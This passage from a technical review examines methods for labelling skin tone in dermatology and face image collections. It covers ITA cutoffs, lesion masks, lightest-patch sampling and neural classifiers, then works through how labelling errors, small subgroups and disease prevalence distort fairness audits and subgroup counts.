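The adapted cutoffs classified skin as too dark. They did well on types V and VI only because they placed so many images at that end of the scale. Every fitted cutoff is at least 15° lower, which corrects much of this shift. However, Groh and colleagues fitted the cutoffs to the same images they used for the test, so the 70 percent figure is optimistic.

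ITA's overall agreement of 70 percent is not evidence that the labels are good. Most of the collection shows lighter skin, so a program that labelled every image type II would have come within one type about 69 percent of the time. ITA does contain some information, because it came within one type on about four in five type V and VI images, whereas that program would have been wrong on all of them.

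### The lightest patch

In *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) proposed a shortcut that relies on lesions usually being in the middle of the picture and darker than the surrounding skin. Their program removes hair, takes eight squares of 20 × 20 pixels from around the edges and uses the one with the highest ITA, so it needs neither a lesion outline nor colour rules.

On Fitzpatrick17k, this method came within one type of the human label 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for the colour rules with the same cutoffs. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei expected it to do better on the ISIC images, which have fewer distracting backgrounds. But it labelled more of them type VI than they found plausible from looking at the images, and they suspected that dark lighting was the cause.

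Instead of healthy skin, the lightest patch may show skin that has lost its pigment or, in a clinical photograph, a pale wall. In the test on generated images, the method was also the most sensitive to lighting. Even after Benčević and colleagues calibrated the method, melanin alone explained only 39 percent of the variance in its ITA values, while melanin and lighting together explained 70 percent.

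### Four methods on the same images

In *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, Kalb and colleagues compared four published methods for labelling skin tone on the 10,015 images of ISIC 2018. The methods used the Kinyanjui mask, a mask based on colour rules, the lightest patch, and colour-balance correction followed by skin detection. With the same cutoffs, they produced clearly different mixes of skin types.

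The colour-balancing method assumes that the average colour of a picture is grey. This is reasonable for a street scene but not for a dermoscopic image, which is mostly skin. Making such an image grey on average removes much of the yellow that ITA depends on and brings b* close to zero, where small errors change the angle most. Kalb and colleagues could not fully reproduce this method, so they used its published results, in which the shares of lighter and darker skin add up to 107 percent.

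Labels from the Kinyanjui mask method and the lightest-patch method differed most for dark skin. Most images that the patch method labelled type VI were labelled type II by the mask method. Every image that the mask method labelled type V or VI was labelled type I by the patch method. Someone testing a melanoma detector on dark skin would therefore have chosen almost entirely different images with each method.

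Much of the disagreement arose because Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had used arctan in the patch program. This function gives the wrong angle when bluish light makes b* negative. For pale skin with an L* of 70 and a b* of −5, arctan gives −76°, or type VI, whereas arctan2 gives 104°, or type I. Switching to arctan2 moved about 21.6 percent of the images from a darker type to type I.

After this correction, the two methods agreed on type III skin or lighter for about 99 percent of the images and on type IV or darker for only eight. Kalb and colleagues showed these eight dark pictures to a dermatologist, who thought the skin was probably type III or lighter. In the images where only the patch method found dark skin, all eight patches had landed on the lesion. The images that the mask method rated darkest included a tongue and ears.

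Kalb and colleagues concluded that ISIC 2018 probably contains no skin of types IV to VI, so no labelling method could make it suitable for testing software on dark skin. Label errors still affected the results of such tests. The same classifier, on the same test images, was least accurate for darker skin, for both ends of the scale or for the lightest skin, depending on the labelling method.

*A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) used a similar method, colour rules and ITA, to label 17,728 dermoscopic images from ISIC, and put 7.94 percent of them in types V and VI. These images are a different selection from ISIC 2018, so they could include more dark skin. But the paper labelled 215 melanomas type VI and only 8 type V, a strange pattern for real patients. The colour rules ignore brightness, so a brown lesion can count as skin. A large, dark melanoma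 would then lower the ITA, and a light-skinned patient would be labelled type VI.

### Healthy skin in uncontrolled light

ITA can fail even when the program measures only healthy skin, so better masks would not solve the whole problem. The very low agreement that Weir and colleagues found between dermoscopic images and a colormeter came from 474 sites with no lesion. Although they had set the cameras' white balance at the start of the study, L* and b* still differed between polarised and non-polarised dermoscope light.

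In *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026) ran a similar test on PAD-UFES-20, a collection of ordinary clinical photographs of lesions with Fitzpatrick types assigned by dermatologists. They cut out 920 patches of healthy skin by hand, avoiding hair, ink and scars, and computed ITA from each patch's average colour.

ITA gave the right type for 22.9 percent of the patches. Labelling every patch type II would have been right for 51.3 percent. Different cutoffs would not have helped much, because the average angles for types I to IV were 49°, 45°, 43° and 44°. A type I patch in shadow had an ITA of −7°, and a type V patch in bright light had an ITA of 59°.

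Part of the mismatch arises because people with different Fitzpatrick types can have similar skin colour. Alipour and colleagues also deliberately included patches with varied lighting. Their results for dark skin are very uncertain because they had only 12 patches of type V and three of type VI. The three type VI patches must come from a single photograph, since PAD-UFES-20 has only one of that type.

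Calibrating the camera can reduce the lighting problem in new pictures. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment* (2026) describes this calibration for cameras built into hair-removal lasers, where an incorrect skin-tone estimate could lead to an unsafe dose. Its program masks the hair and corrects the colours using spectrophotometer measurements before computing ITA.

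### Learning the label from examples

Another option is to train a neural network on images that people have already labelled. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* to find out how often medical textbooks show dark skin. Earlier researchers had needed more than 100 hours to label the pictures in such books by hand.

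STAR-ED extracts the pictures from a textbook file, discards those that don't show skin, such as diagrams and microscope images, and uses colour to mask clothing and background. A ResNet-18 neural network then classifies the skin as type I to IV or type V to VI. Tadesse and colleagues trained the network on Fitzpatrick17k, so its training labels came from Scale AI's raters.

Tadesse and colleagues tested the network on DermEducation, a separate collection of 2,247 skin images that dermatologists use to study for exams. A medical student had labelled the images and a dermatologist had reviewed the labels. The network's F1 score was 0.91, compared with 0.36 for ITA. F1 combines precision (the share of images given a label that belong in that group) with recall (the share of images in the group that are given the label). The reported scores are averages over the two groups, weighted by group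 size.

The weighting makes the score of 0.91 look better than it is. Because 86 percent of the images show types I to IV, a program that gave every image that label would score about 0.80. A fairer measure is the area under the ROC curve, which was 0.87. If one image is drawn at random from each group, the network has an 87 percent chance of rating the darker one as more likely to be type V or VI, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

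ITA scores far below the constant answer. If Tadesse and colleagues weighted both scores the same way, ITA must have put more than two thirds of the lighter images in the dark group. Groh and colleagues corrected this same error by lowering the cutoffs, so the comparison probably understates how much information ITA contains. The network's advantage is that it learns its own boundary from examples.

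STAR-ED does not remove the lesion. On 22 photographs in which a dermatologist had outlined the healthy skin, the area marked by both the program and the dermatologist averaged only 51 percent of the area marked by either. The network may have learned to ignore some of the diseased skin, but nobody has tested this. STAR-ED's two groups, brown and black skin in one and everything else in the other, are also too broad for many audits. Type IV counts as light, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru counted it as dark.

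### Finding the arm and the nose

When a clinical picture shows the whole body, a program can again use landmarks. In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) labelled pictures from body scans of 214 patients at a hospital in Munich, including 109 pictures of faces. They left out patients with reddened skin or tattoos in the relevant places because the program, unlike a doctor, can't look elsewhere for normal skin.

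For the arm, they used DensePose, a program that assigns each pixel of a person to a body part, and averaged ITA over the forearms. For the face, they used OpenFace, which locates facial features, and averaged just four pixels along the bridge of the nose. They chose the nose because it is usually well lit and free of hair, but a shiny spot could distort an average of four pixels.

The cutoffs for converting individual typology angle (ITA) to the Monk scale lie halfway between the angles computed for neighbouring swatches, of which there are ten. Two researchers labelled the same pictures on both scales and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The table gives the agreement between the program's labels and theirs for the real patients.

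| Body part and scale | Exact match | Within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Face, Monk | Not reported | 89% |
| Arm, Monk | Not reported | 92% |
| Face, Fitzpatrick | 20% | 42% |
| Arm, Fitzpatrick | 0.5% | 6% |

Ulrich and colleagues report 89 to 92 percent accuracy for the Monk scale and 0.5 to 20 percent for the Fitzpatrick scale. These figures are not comparable because the researchers allowed an error of 10 percent of the scale, which permits a miss of one tone on the Monk scale but requires an exact match on the Fitzpatrick scale. When a one-step error is allowed on both, accuracy is still much higher for the Monk scale.

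They justify the allowance by saying that each Monk tone covers a narrow range of ITA, but the middle tones cover wider ranges than the usual ITA bins for Fitzpatrick types II to IV. Tone 5 covers 27 degrees and Tone 6 covers 35, while those bins cover 13 to 18. If the program chooses Tone 6, a human label of Tone 5, 6 or 7 counts as correct, and together those tones cover 95 degrees. Tones 1 to 4, at the light end of the scale, all require an ITA above 57.5°, which is lighter than the threshold for dermatologists' "very light" category.

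The result for arms on the Fitzpatrick scale also points to a measurement problem. The program matched the researchers on one arm out of 214, whereas random guessing would have matched about 36. A likely cause is that the forearms consistently came out too dark or too light for the cutoffs, and that the wide Monk categories hid the same shift. Ulrich and colleagues suggest instead that people consider hair colour, eye colour and tanning when they assign a Fitzpatrick type, but that would produce scattered errors rather than an almost complete failure to match.

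The clinic had few patients with dark skin, so Ulrich and colleagues added AI-generated pictures of 551 faces and 511 arms. These pictures provide most of the evidence for the darkest tones. The program came within one Monk tone of the researchers' labels on 84 percent of the faces and 89 percent of the arms. The pictures are a weak substitute for patients because their lighting is more uniform and they lack the blemishes of real skin. Nobody can measure the skin in an artificial picture, so the test shows only whether the program's labels agree with the researchers'. Agreement for individual Monk tones ranged from 0 to 99.7 percent, and the average across tones for real patients was 66 to 68 percent.

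### The methods side by side

The agreement figures below use different measures and different references, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | Skin measured | Scale | Reference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyanjui and colleagues | Outside a learned lesion mask | ITA, eight bins | ITA with human outlines | Average difference 0.43° (ISIC 2018), 3.57° (SD-136) |
| Parikh and colleagues | Largest colour cluster outside the lesion | ITA, four groups | None | Not measured |
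| Groh and colleagues | Skin-coloured pixels | Fitzpatrick | Scale AI's raters | 53% within one type; 70% with fitted cutoffs |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Lightest of eight edge patches | Fitzpatrick | Scale AI's raters | 61% within one type |
| Weir and colleagues | Dermoscopic images of lesion-free skin | ITA in degrees | Colormeter | Intraclass correlation 0.00–0.19 |
| Alipour and colleagues | Patches cut out by hand | Fitzpatrick | Dermatologists | 23% exact |
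| Tadesse and colleagues | Skin-coloured pixels, read by a neural network | Types I–IV or V–VI | Medical student, checked by a dermatologist | F1 0.91; area under the curve 0.87 |
| Ulrich and colleagues | Forearm or bridge of the nose | Monk | Two researchers | 89–92% within one tone on real patients |

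## Subgroup sizes by skin tone, gender and age

Errors in skin-tone labels carry over into subgroup counts. Dark skin is scarce in most large collections regardless of the labelling method, but its measured share can vary several-fold depending on the method and the cutoff for "dark".

### Face photographs

Less than 1 percent of CelebA's 202,599 photographs, or at most about 2,000, fall in the darkest ITA category. At about 20 photographs per celebrity, these photographs could show only about a hundred people. But ITA labels each photograph separately, so lighting can wrongly add pictures to the category or leave them out.

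In CelebA, leaving people out of the darker-skinned group is probably the more common error. *TARA* (2020), which tests a way of making image classifiers fairer, also computed ITA for CelebA and found that bright lights had made many celebrities' skin look lighter than it is. It split the photographs at an ITA of 28°, which put almost everyone labelled "Pale Skin" on the lighter side. This is a useful check on the light end of the scale, but it can't show whether ITA separates brown skin from very dark skin.

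The share of faces counted as dark-skinned depends as much on the cutoff as on the lighting. Thong and colleagues classed skin with an L* below 60 as dark, which put about a quarter of the faces in CelebAMask-HQ in their two dark groups. The reported share for CelebA can therefore be under 1 percent or about 25 percent, even when the images show the same kind of people.

Matias and colleagues used SkinToneNet to estimate the mix of Monk tones in CelebA, VGGFace2, IMDB Faces and other widely used face collections. In its predictions, none of the collections had a significant share of Tones 6 to 10, the darker half of the scale, and Tone 1, the lightest, was also scarce. Even in FACET and FairFace, both designed for fairness tests, only Tones 3 to 5 were well represented.

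The result for the darker half is more reliable than a count of any single tone would be, because the total changes only when faces are misclassified across the line between Tones 5 and 6. Such errors could still be common, since SkinToneNet performed worse on faces from outside collections.

Matias and colleagues compare the collections with an ideal in which each tone makes up 10 percent of the images. This is a sensible target for a test set because it gives each tone enough images. A collection can miss the target and still be a fair sample of the population it came from, because the target isn't an estimate of how common each tone is among people.

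Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs, has about 8.6 light-skinned faces for every dark-skinned one (10 percent dark-skinned), 3.1 masculine faces for every feminine one (24 percent feminine) and 2.4 older faces for every younger one (29 percent young).

Annotators labelled the skin tone and gender of people in 15,762 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes for training and testing image software. They found only 226 darker-skinned women, about one for every 70 images.

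### Clinical images

Fitzpatrick17k has the best-known counts among clinical collections. They come from Scale AI's raters and leave out the 565 images labelled "unknown".

| Fitzpatrick type | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2,947 | 18.4% |
| II | 4,808 | 30.0% |
| III | 3,308 | 20.7% |
| IV | 2,781 | 17.4% |
| V | 1,533 | 9.6% |
| VI | 635 | 4.0% |

Types I to IV have 13,844 images and types V and VI have 2,168, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. The collection covers 114 skin conditions, so type VI has fewer than six images per condition on average. The counts for individual types are less certain than they look, because Centaur Labs' crowd put almost twice as many images in type I as the table shows.

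Fitzpatrick17k is diverse by the standards of the field. *SkinCon* (2023), a set of skin images in which experts marked features such as macules (small flat spots), reports that two older lesion image sets, PH2 and Derm7pt, lack dark skin tones. SkinCon's own images came from sources with deliberately varied skin tones, but types V and VI still made up a smaller share of them than types I to IV.

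Kinyanjui and colleagues found ITA distributions in ISIC 2018 and SD-136 consistent with dark skin being underrepresented. Kalb and colleagues concluded that ISIC 2018 probably has no images of skin types IV to VI.

Most dermatology datasets have no skin-tone counts to report. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) describes a review of 70 studies of software for assessing skin disease, only 7 of which gave any information about skin tone for at least one dataset. Another review, which searched for every public collection of skin images, found that few publishers had recorded skin type, and those who had recorded it had few images of darker skin.

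Missing skin-tone labels help explain why counts that combine skin tone with gender and age are rare. According to *DermDiff* (2025), the ISIC collections from 2016 to 2020 record each patient's sex and approximate age but not their skin tone. Researchers have to add skin-tone labels before they can count patients by all three.

### An audit of 1.1 million skin images

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public collections into SkinMap, an archive that covers almost the whole field. It holds 1,135,082 images after they removed duplicates. Gesund.at reported on December 4, 2026, in *KI erkennt nur, was sie kennt*, that University Hospital Basel was testing a clinical use of SkinMap.

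To fill in the missing labels, Gröger and colleagues trained 11 neural networks on the images and combined their outputs to turn each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. They then fitted simple statistical models to the labeled images and used them to predict skin type, age, sex and origin for the rest. This raised skin-type coverage by 97.1 percentage points, so fewer than 3 percent of the images had a skin-type label originally.

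Skin types II and III account for 78.9 percent of the archive, while types V and VI make up 5.8 percent, or about 66,000 images. People aged 30 to 49 account for 48.4 percent, and children under 18 make up 3.0 percent, or about 34,000 images. The sexes are more evenly balanced, with 43.7 percent female.

Gröger and colleagues compare these shares with a baseline for dermatology patients worldwide, in which 43.8 percent have type V or VI skin and 31.2 percent are children. They built the baseline from outpatient records, study cohorts and world population figures, so it is less reliable than a count of visits. The figure for children equals the share of under-18s in the World Health Organization's standard world population, which they cite, so it seems to describe the general population rather than dermatology patients. A better baseline would hardly close the gap between 5.8 and 43.8 percent,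 but the exact size of the gap means little.

ISIC 2024 and Derm1M together hold 72 percent of the archive's images. ISIC 2024 contributes 401,059 small crops from whole-body photographs of patients, and Derm1M contributes 412,038 images from educational material on the web. Almost all whole-body photography is of fair-skinned adults in Europe and North America. If ISIC 2024 had no images of skin types V and VI, those types would make up about 9 percent of the rest of the archive.

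The predicted skin types are also uncertain. On held-out images from the same collections, the average F1 score over the six types was 0.57, compared with 0.17 for random predictions. When the types were merged into broader groups, the score was 0.75, compared with 0.34 for random predictions. On PAD-UFES-20, which was not used to train the networks, the six-type score was only 0.29, compared with 0.20 for random predictions. Most errors were between neighbouring types, so they affect the combined count for types V and VI less than the count for either type alone.

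The predicted shares closely match the shares among images with original labels. Children, for example, make up 3.0 percent of the predicted labels and 2.8 percent of the original ones. Gröger and colleagues find this reassuring, but it is weak support because the prediction models were trained on those same labelled images and would tend to reproduce their proportions. In a more persuasive test on 150 cases, five dermatologists agreed with the predictions more than they agreed with one another across the various attributes.

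SkinMap comes closest to counting clinical images by skin tone, gender and age together, but Gröger and colleagues publish the combinations as heat maps without numbers. Most images show people aged 30 to 70 with type II or III skin. Very few show elderly patients with type VI skin, and Gröger and colleagues describe the group of children with types V and VI as "effectively empty".

PASSION, one of the archive's 29 collections, has 4,145 images from Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania, and Gröger and colleagues call it a paediatric dataset of pigmented skin. If only half its images show children with type V or VI skin, the archive has about 2,000 images of this group. That is less than 0.2 percent of the archive, so the group would look empty on a heat map of a million images, but it is enough for some tests.

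### Why combined groups shrink

Dividing a dataset by two skin tones, two genders and two age groups creates eight subgroups. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, the largest imbalance in any single attribute is 8.6 to 1. If the attributes were unrelated, their imbalances would multiply, and older light-skinned men would outnumber younger dark-skinned women by 8.6 × 3.1 × 2.4, or about 64 to 1.

In practice, skin tone, gender and age are usually related, so multiplying their separate shares gives the wrong subgroup sizes. The table shows two illustrative breakdowns of 10,000 faces, based on the ratios from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Both have the same totals for skin tone, gender and age, apart from rounding. The "unrelated" column multiplies the separate shares. The "related" column assumes that the women are younger than the men on average and that 90 percent of the dark-skinned people are men.

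| Group | Unrelated | Related |
|---|---|---|
| Light, masculine, older | 4,781 | 5,398 |
| Light, masculine, younger | 1,992 | 1,221 |
| Light, feminine, older | 1,542 | 1,189 |
| Light, feminine, younger | 643 | 1,150 |
| Dark, masculine, older | 556 | 442 |
| Dark, masculine, younger | 232 | 500 |
| Dark, feminine, older | 179 | 30 |
| Dark, feminine, younger | 75 | 70 |

Multiplication gives an estimate of 179 older dark-skinned women, six times the number in the "related" column. For younger dark-skinned men, it gives less than half the number in that column. The three published ratios alone are not enough to tell which column is closer to the truth.

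Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two test sets, IJB-A and Adience. IJB-A had a larger share of darker-skinned people than Adience (20.4 against 13.8 percent) but a smaller share of darker-skinned women (4.4 against 7.4 percent), because most of the darker-skinned people in IJB-A were men.

In CelebA, a subgroup defined by skin tone, gender and age may include very few people. As a rough example, if 2,000 photographs are in the darkest category, 60 percent of them show women, and 20 percent of those photographs lack the attribute "Young", then 240 photographs show older women with the darkest skin. At 20 photographs per person, they could show only 12 celebrities.

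Subgroups in clinical collections are more likely to be empty because researchers divide the images more finely. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) sorts real melanoma images from MILK10k, a recent ISIC collection, by two sexes, eight age groups and six Fitzpatrick types. Many of the 96 resulting cells are empty.

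The grid has no cell counts, but the detection rates that Watanabe and colleagues report indicate how small some groups are. Three programs detected 12.50, 31.25 and 68.75 percent of the type I melanomas. These rates are exactly 2/16, 5/16 and 11/16, so the group must have 16 images or a multiple of 16. One program detected 34.78 percent of the type V melanomas, which fits 8 out of 23.

If 16 type I images are divided among 16 combinations of sex and age, each combination has an average of one image. Even if every combination were equally likely, chance would leave over a third of them empty. The real distribution is far less even. Watanabe and colleagues trained an image generator on roughly 500,000 ISIC images, and the 60-year age group made up 12.5 percent of the training data. The 10-year and 20-year groups made up 0.35 and 0.66 percent, or about 1,750 and 3,300 images before any division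 by sex or skin type.

### How labelling errors distort small groups

The calculations so far have assumed correct labels, but even a fairly accurate labelling program can greatly overstate the size of a small group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 faces truly have the darkest skin. If the program correctly labels 80 percent of those (160 faces) and wrongly adds 3 percent of the other 9,800 (294 faces), the "darkest" group will have 454 faces. That is more than twice the true number, and only 35 percent of them belong there.

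An audit with these labels will understate any difference in the software's accuracy between skin-tone groups. Suppose a smile detector is right on 75 percent of the truly darkest faces and 95 percent of the others. Of the 454 faces labelled darkest, 160 are labelled correctly, so the detector's accuracy on this group is (160 × 75 + 294 × 95)/454, or 88 percent. On the remaining faces, which include the 40 dark-skinned people the labelling program missed, it is 94.9 percent. The audit would therefore show a gap of about 7 percentage points, when the true gap is 20.

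In general, if the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's errors:

measured gap = true gap × (P − M)

P is the share of faces labelled darkest that truly are, and M is the share of all other faces that are truly darkest. In the example, 20 × (0.352 − 0.004) is 7.0. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Truly darkest, of 10,000 | Found | Wrongly added | Size of labelled group | Correct | Measured gap |
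|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 3% | 454 | 35% | 7.0 points |
| 200 | 100% | 3% | 494 | 40% | 8.1 points |
| 200 | 80% | 0.5% | 209 | 77% | 15.2 points |
| 2,000 | 80% | 3% | 1,840 | 87% | 16.4 points |

Mislabelling fewer of the other faces as dark-skinned brings the measured gap much closer to the true one, because there are 49 times as many of them, while finding every dark-skinned face barely helps. In the last row, the original labelling program is used on a collection with ten times as many dark-skinned people, and the measured gap is much more accurate. The same error rates therefore distort the gap most in collections with the fewest dark-skinned people, where an audit is most needed.

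Labelling errors are often correlated with the detector's errors, in which case the formula fails. If the 294 wrongly added faces are dim photographs of lighter-skinned people, on which the detector is right only 80 percent of the time, the measured gap becomes nearly 17 points. About 10 of those points come from poor lighting and only 7 from skin tone, even though the total is close to the true gap of 20.

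An analyst who knows a labelling program's error rates can at least correct the counts:

true share = (labelled share − A)/(F − A)

F is the share of the group that the program finds, and A is the share of others that it wrongly adds. For the 454 faces, (4.54 − 3)/(80 − 3) gives the true 2 percent. The result depends heavily on F and A. For SkinMap's 5.8 percent for types V and VI, an F of 80 percent and an A of 3 percent would give a true share of 3.6 percent, while an F of 60 percent and an A of 1 percent would give 8.1 percent. These rates are only examples, but they show that predicted labels are not precise enough to justify reporting shares to one decimal place. Both shares would still be far below the baseline's 43.8 percent.

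### What a small group can show

Even when every label is correct, chance affects the accuracy measured for a subgroup. If a program is right on 80 percent of n test images, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n). The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so reducing it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many images.

| Images | Margin at 80% accuracy | A group of this size |
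|---|---|---|
| 16 | ±20 points | Type I melanomas in MILK10k, if there are 16 |
| 30 | ±14 points | Older dark-skinned women in the "related" column |
| 226 | ±5 points | Darker-skinned women in the annotated COCO images |
| 635 | ±3 points | Type VI in Fitzpatrick17k |
| 3,000 | ±1.4 points | |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest groups, but the conclusion still holds. With 30 images of darker-skinned faces and 3,000 of lighter-skinned faces, the margin on the gap between the groups is also about 14 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so adding more light-skinned faces would barely narrow it. A measured gap of 10 points would be compatible with no difference or with a difference of more than 20 points.

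These margins assume all the images are available for testing. Researchers usually train on most of a collection. If they kept a fifth of Fitzpatrick17k for testing, type VI would have about 127 images and a margin of 7 points. Diverse Dermatology Images, which was made for testing, has 656 images in three skin-type groups. If the groups were equal, each would have about 219 images and a margin of just over 5 points.

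The formula also assumes that the result for each photograph is independent, but a program that fails on one photograph of a person is more likely to fail on others of the same person. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of photographs per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person. With 20 celebrities, 20 photographs each and an r of 0.3, the 400 photographs are equivalent to only about 60 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 4 points to 10.

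Small groups also produce false alarms when there are many of them. If each cell in the 96-cell grid had 30 images and a program were right 80 percent of the time for everyone, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one cell would score 60 percent or lower through bad luck. An auditor who reports the worst cell without its margin of error could therefore report a 20-point shortfall that doesn't exist.

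### Disease prevalence as an explanation

Some of the imbalance in clinical images has a medical cause. The ISIC collections exist mainly to help detect melanoma, which is much rarer in people with dark skin. A hospital that photographed every melanoma it treated would therefore have few pictures of dark skin, even if it treated all its patients alike.

Differences in disease rates can have a large effect on subgroup sizes. Suppose melanoma is 20 times as common in light-skinned people as in dark-skinned people, and a hospital serves equal numbers of both. Only one melanoma in 21, or 4.8 percent, will be on dark skin. If 15 percent of the people it serves have dark skin, the figure falls to 0.9 percent. A share that low would not prove that anyone had neglected dark-skinned patients.

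Gröger and colleagues think the shortage of children partly reflects real differences in disease, because skin-cancer archives dominate the data, and partly reflects stricter rules on consent and privacy. But they point out that common childhood conditions such as eczema are also scarce in general dermatology collections, where a focus on cancer can't explain the shortage.

Cancer cannot explain the shortage of dark skin in Fitzpatrick17k. Only 4,311 of its 16,577 images show tumours or other growths, according to *DermDiff*. The rest show other conditions, yet types V and VI make up only 13.5 percent of the labelled images. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024) reports that most existing datasets contain too much skin cancer and that few cover everyday infections, allergies and short-lived rashes. The people who build an archive choose whether to focus on melanoma,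 so the prevalence of melanoma explains the mix of skin tones only once they have made that choice.

Geography probably accounts for much of the rest. The images in SkinMap come almost entirely from North America, Western Europe and Australia. HAM10000, for example, comes from Vienna and Queensland. A clinic in either place could photograph every patient and still collect few images of dark skin, so a dataset that represents the clinic's own patients well might still represent patients worldwide badly.

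Collections from elsewhere show that such images can be obtained. Besides PASSION, SkinMap includes DermaCon-IN, with 5,450 images from India, of which 2,227 show infections and 1,592 show inflammatory disease. Together these two collections supply less than 1 percent of the archive. Gröger and colleagues also tracked how many diseases, counted by international diagnostic code, the public images covered each year. The number was still growing for skin types I and II but had stayed close to zero for types V and VI.

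To measure an 80 percent detection rate on dark skin to within 5 percentage points, a test of melanoma software needs about 250 melanomas on dark skin. A hospital where one melanoma in 21 is on dark skin would have to collect more than 5,000 melanomas to get that many without selecting for skin tone. Choosing cases by skin tone, as the Stanford researchers did for Diverse Dermatology Images, is much quicker.

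Differences in cancer prevalence can also distort comparisons of accuracy between skin tones. Suppose a program correctly identifies 70 percent of cancers and 90 percent of harmless lesions, whatever the patient's skin tone. If 30 percent of the light-skinned images and 5 percent of the dark-skinned images show cancer, its overall accuracy is 84 percent on light skin and 89 percent on dark skin. The program appears to work better on dark skin only because a smaller share of those images show cancer, which it identifies less reliably than harmless lesions. Comparing the rates for cancers and harmless lesions separately removes this effect, but the rate for cancers on dark skin then depends on very few images.

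## Effects on models trained on celebrity faces

A model trained on CelebA may do worse on dark-skinned faces because the training set contains too few of them. Another possible cause is bias in the target labels, which are the answers the model learns to give. A third is that the photographs of dark-skinned people may be dimmer or blurrier than the rest, which makes them harder for any model to classify.

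Each cause of an accuracy gap needs a different remedy. Suppose a smile detector is right on 95 percent of light-skinned faces and 80 percent of dark-skinned ones. If its training set had too few dark-skinned faces, adding more should narrow the gap. If annotators often misjudged smiles on dark-skinned faces, the same annotators would repeat their mistakes on new photographs. If the dark-skinned faces in the test set are badly lit, replacing them with better-lit photographs would narrow the gap without any change to the model.

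The measured gap is 15 points in all three cases, so researchers can identify the cause only by changing one factor at a time. Most studies of celebrity faces have instead measured gaps in finished models, as *Gender Shades* did with commercial products.

### Gaps in recognising celebrities

Dullerud and colleagues measured skin-tone gaps in models that recognise CelebA's celebrities. They used deep metric learning, which trains a network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that photographs of the same person get similar lists. They tested the embeddings by measuring recall@1, the share of photographs whose closest match shows the same person. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier, logistic regression, could name the person from the embedding.

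The table shows results for three standard training methods, as percentages. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means that results were better for the three lightest skin-tone categories than for the three darkest.

| Training method | Recall@1, all photographs | Recall@1 gap | Classifier accuracy, all photographs | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 92.2 | 12.2 | 83.1 | 8.2 |
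| ArcFace | 88.8 | 12.8 | 89.0 | 6.9 |
| N-pair loss | 11.0 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The N-pair model has almost no gap because it failed on nearly everyone, so a small gap means little without the overall accuracy.

For margin loss, almost the whole recall@1 gap comes from type VI, the darkest category. Dullerud and colleagues subtracted the average result for types IV to VI from the average for types I to III, so each type counts equally, although type VI makes up less than 1 percent of the photographs and type IV about 15 percent. When they left out type VI, the recall@1 gap fell from 12.2 points to 0.5, and the accuracy gap fell from 8.2 to 1.8. From these figures, recall@1 for type VI works out to about 36 points below the average for types I to III, and accuracy to about 21 points below. If each photograph counted equally, type VI would add at most about 2 points to the recall@1 gap, compared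 with about 12 in the published figure.

Either a shortage of type VI photographs or differences in lighting could explain this result. Dullerud and colleagues assigned skin types from pixel colour, so type VI includes dim photographs of people with lighter skin. A photograph that is much darker than the celebrity's other photographs is hard to match, whatever the person's skin tone. The model also did worse on type I, the lightest category, than on type II (recall@1 of 85.8 percent against 93.0 percent), perhaps because some type I photographs were overexposed. Dullerud and colleagues say they do not assume that imbalance is the only source of bias in the face datasets.

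The results for Labeled Faces in the Wild also show that the largest group is not always recognized most accurately. White people made up 86 percent of the training images and Black people 4 percent, yet a classifier trained on the embeddings correctly named 79 percent of the White faces and 85 percent of the Black faces. One possible reason is that the classifier had many more White people to choose among. Recall@1 was higher for White faces (39 percent) than for Black faces (33 percent), so the direction of the gap depended on the measure. These groups are based on automated race labels, not skin tone.

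### An experiment with birds and cars

To test the effect of scarcity directly, Dullerud and colleagues used standard collections of bird and car photographs, which have similar numbers of images for each bird species or car model. They removed 90 percent of the training images for 50 randomly chosen species or models and added images of the others to keep the total the same. They repeated this with ten different random selections. As a control, they trained the same networks on the original balanced data.

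With margin loss, the recall@1 gap between common and rare birds was 21 points, compared with less than 2 points in the control. Because the researchers changed only the number of images and chose the rare species at random, the shortage of images must have caused nearly all of this gap.

They then froze the network and trained a logistic regression classifier on its embeddings of the original, balanced photographs. These included as many examples of the rare birds as of the others, but the classifier was still 13 points less accurate on the rare birds, compared with a gap of about 1 point in the control. Three other training methods left gaps of 13 to 18 points on birds, and most methods left gaps of 12 to 16 points on cars.

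Rebalancing came too late because the final classifier receives only the embeddings. If the network was trained on just three photographs each of two similar sparrow species, it may never have learned to detect the stripe that distinguishes them, in which case it will give both species nearly the same embedding. Hundreds of extra photographs would then only give the classifier more overlapping points, so the network itself has to learn to detect the stripe.

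The gap that remained after rebalancing depended heavily on the type of final classifier. For birds and margin loss, it was 33 points with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but only 4 points with a support vector machine, which looks for the widest boundary between classes. Both classifiers used the same embeddings, so the embeddings must have contained much of the information needed to recognise the rare birds.

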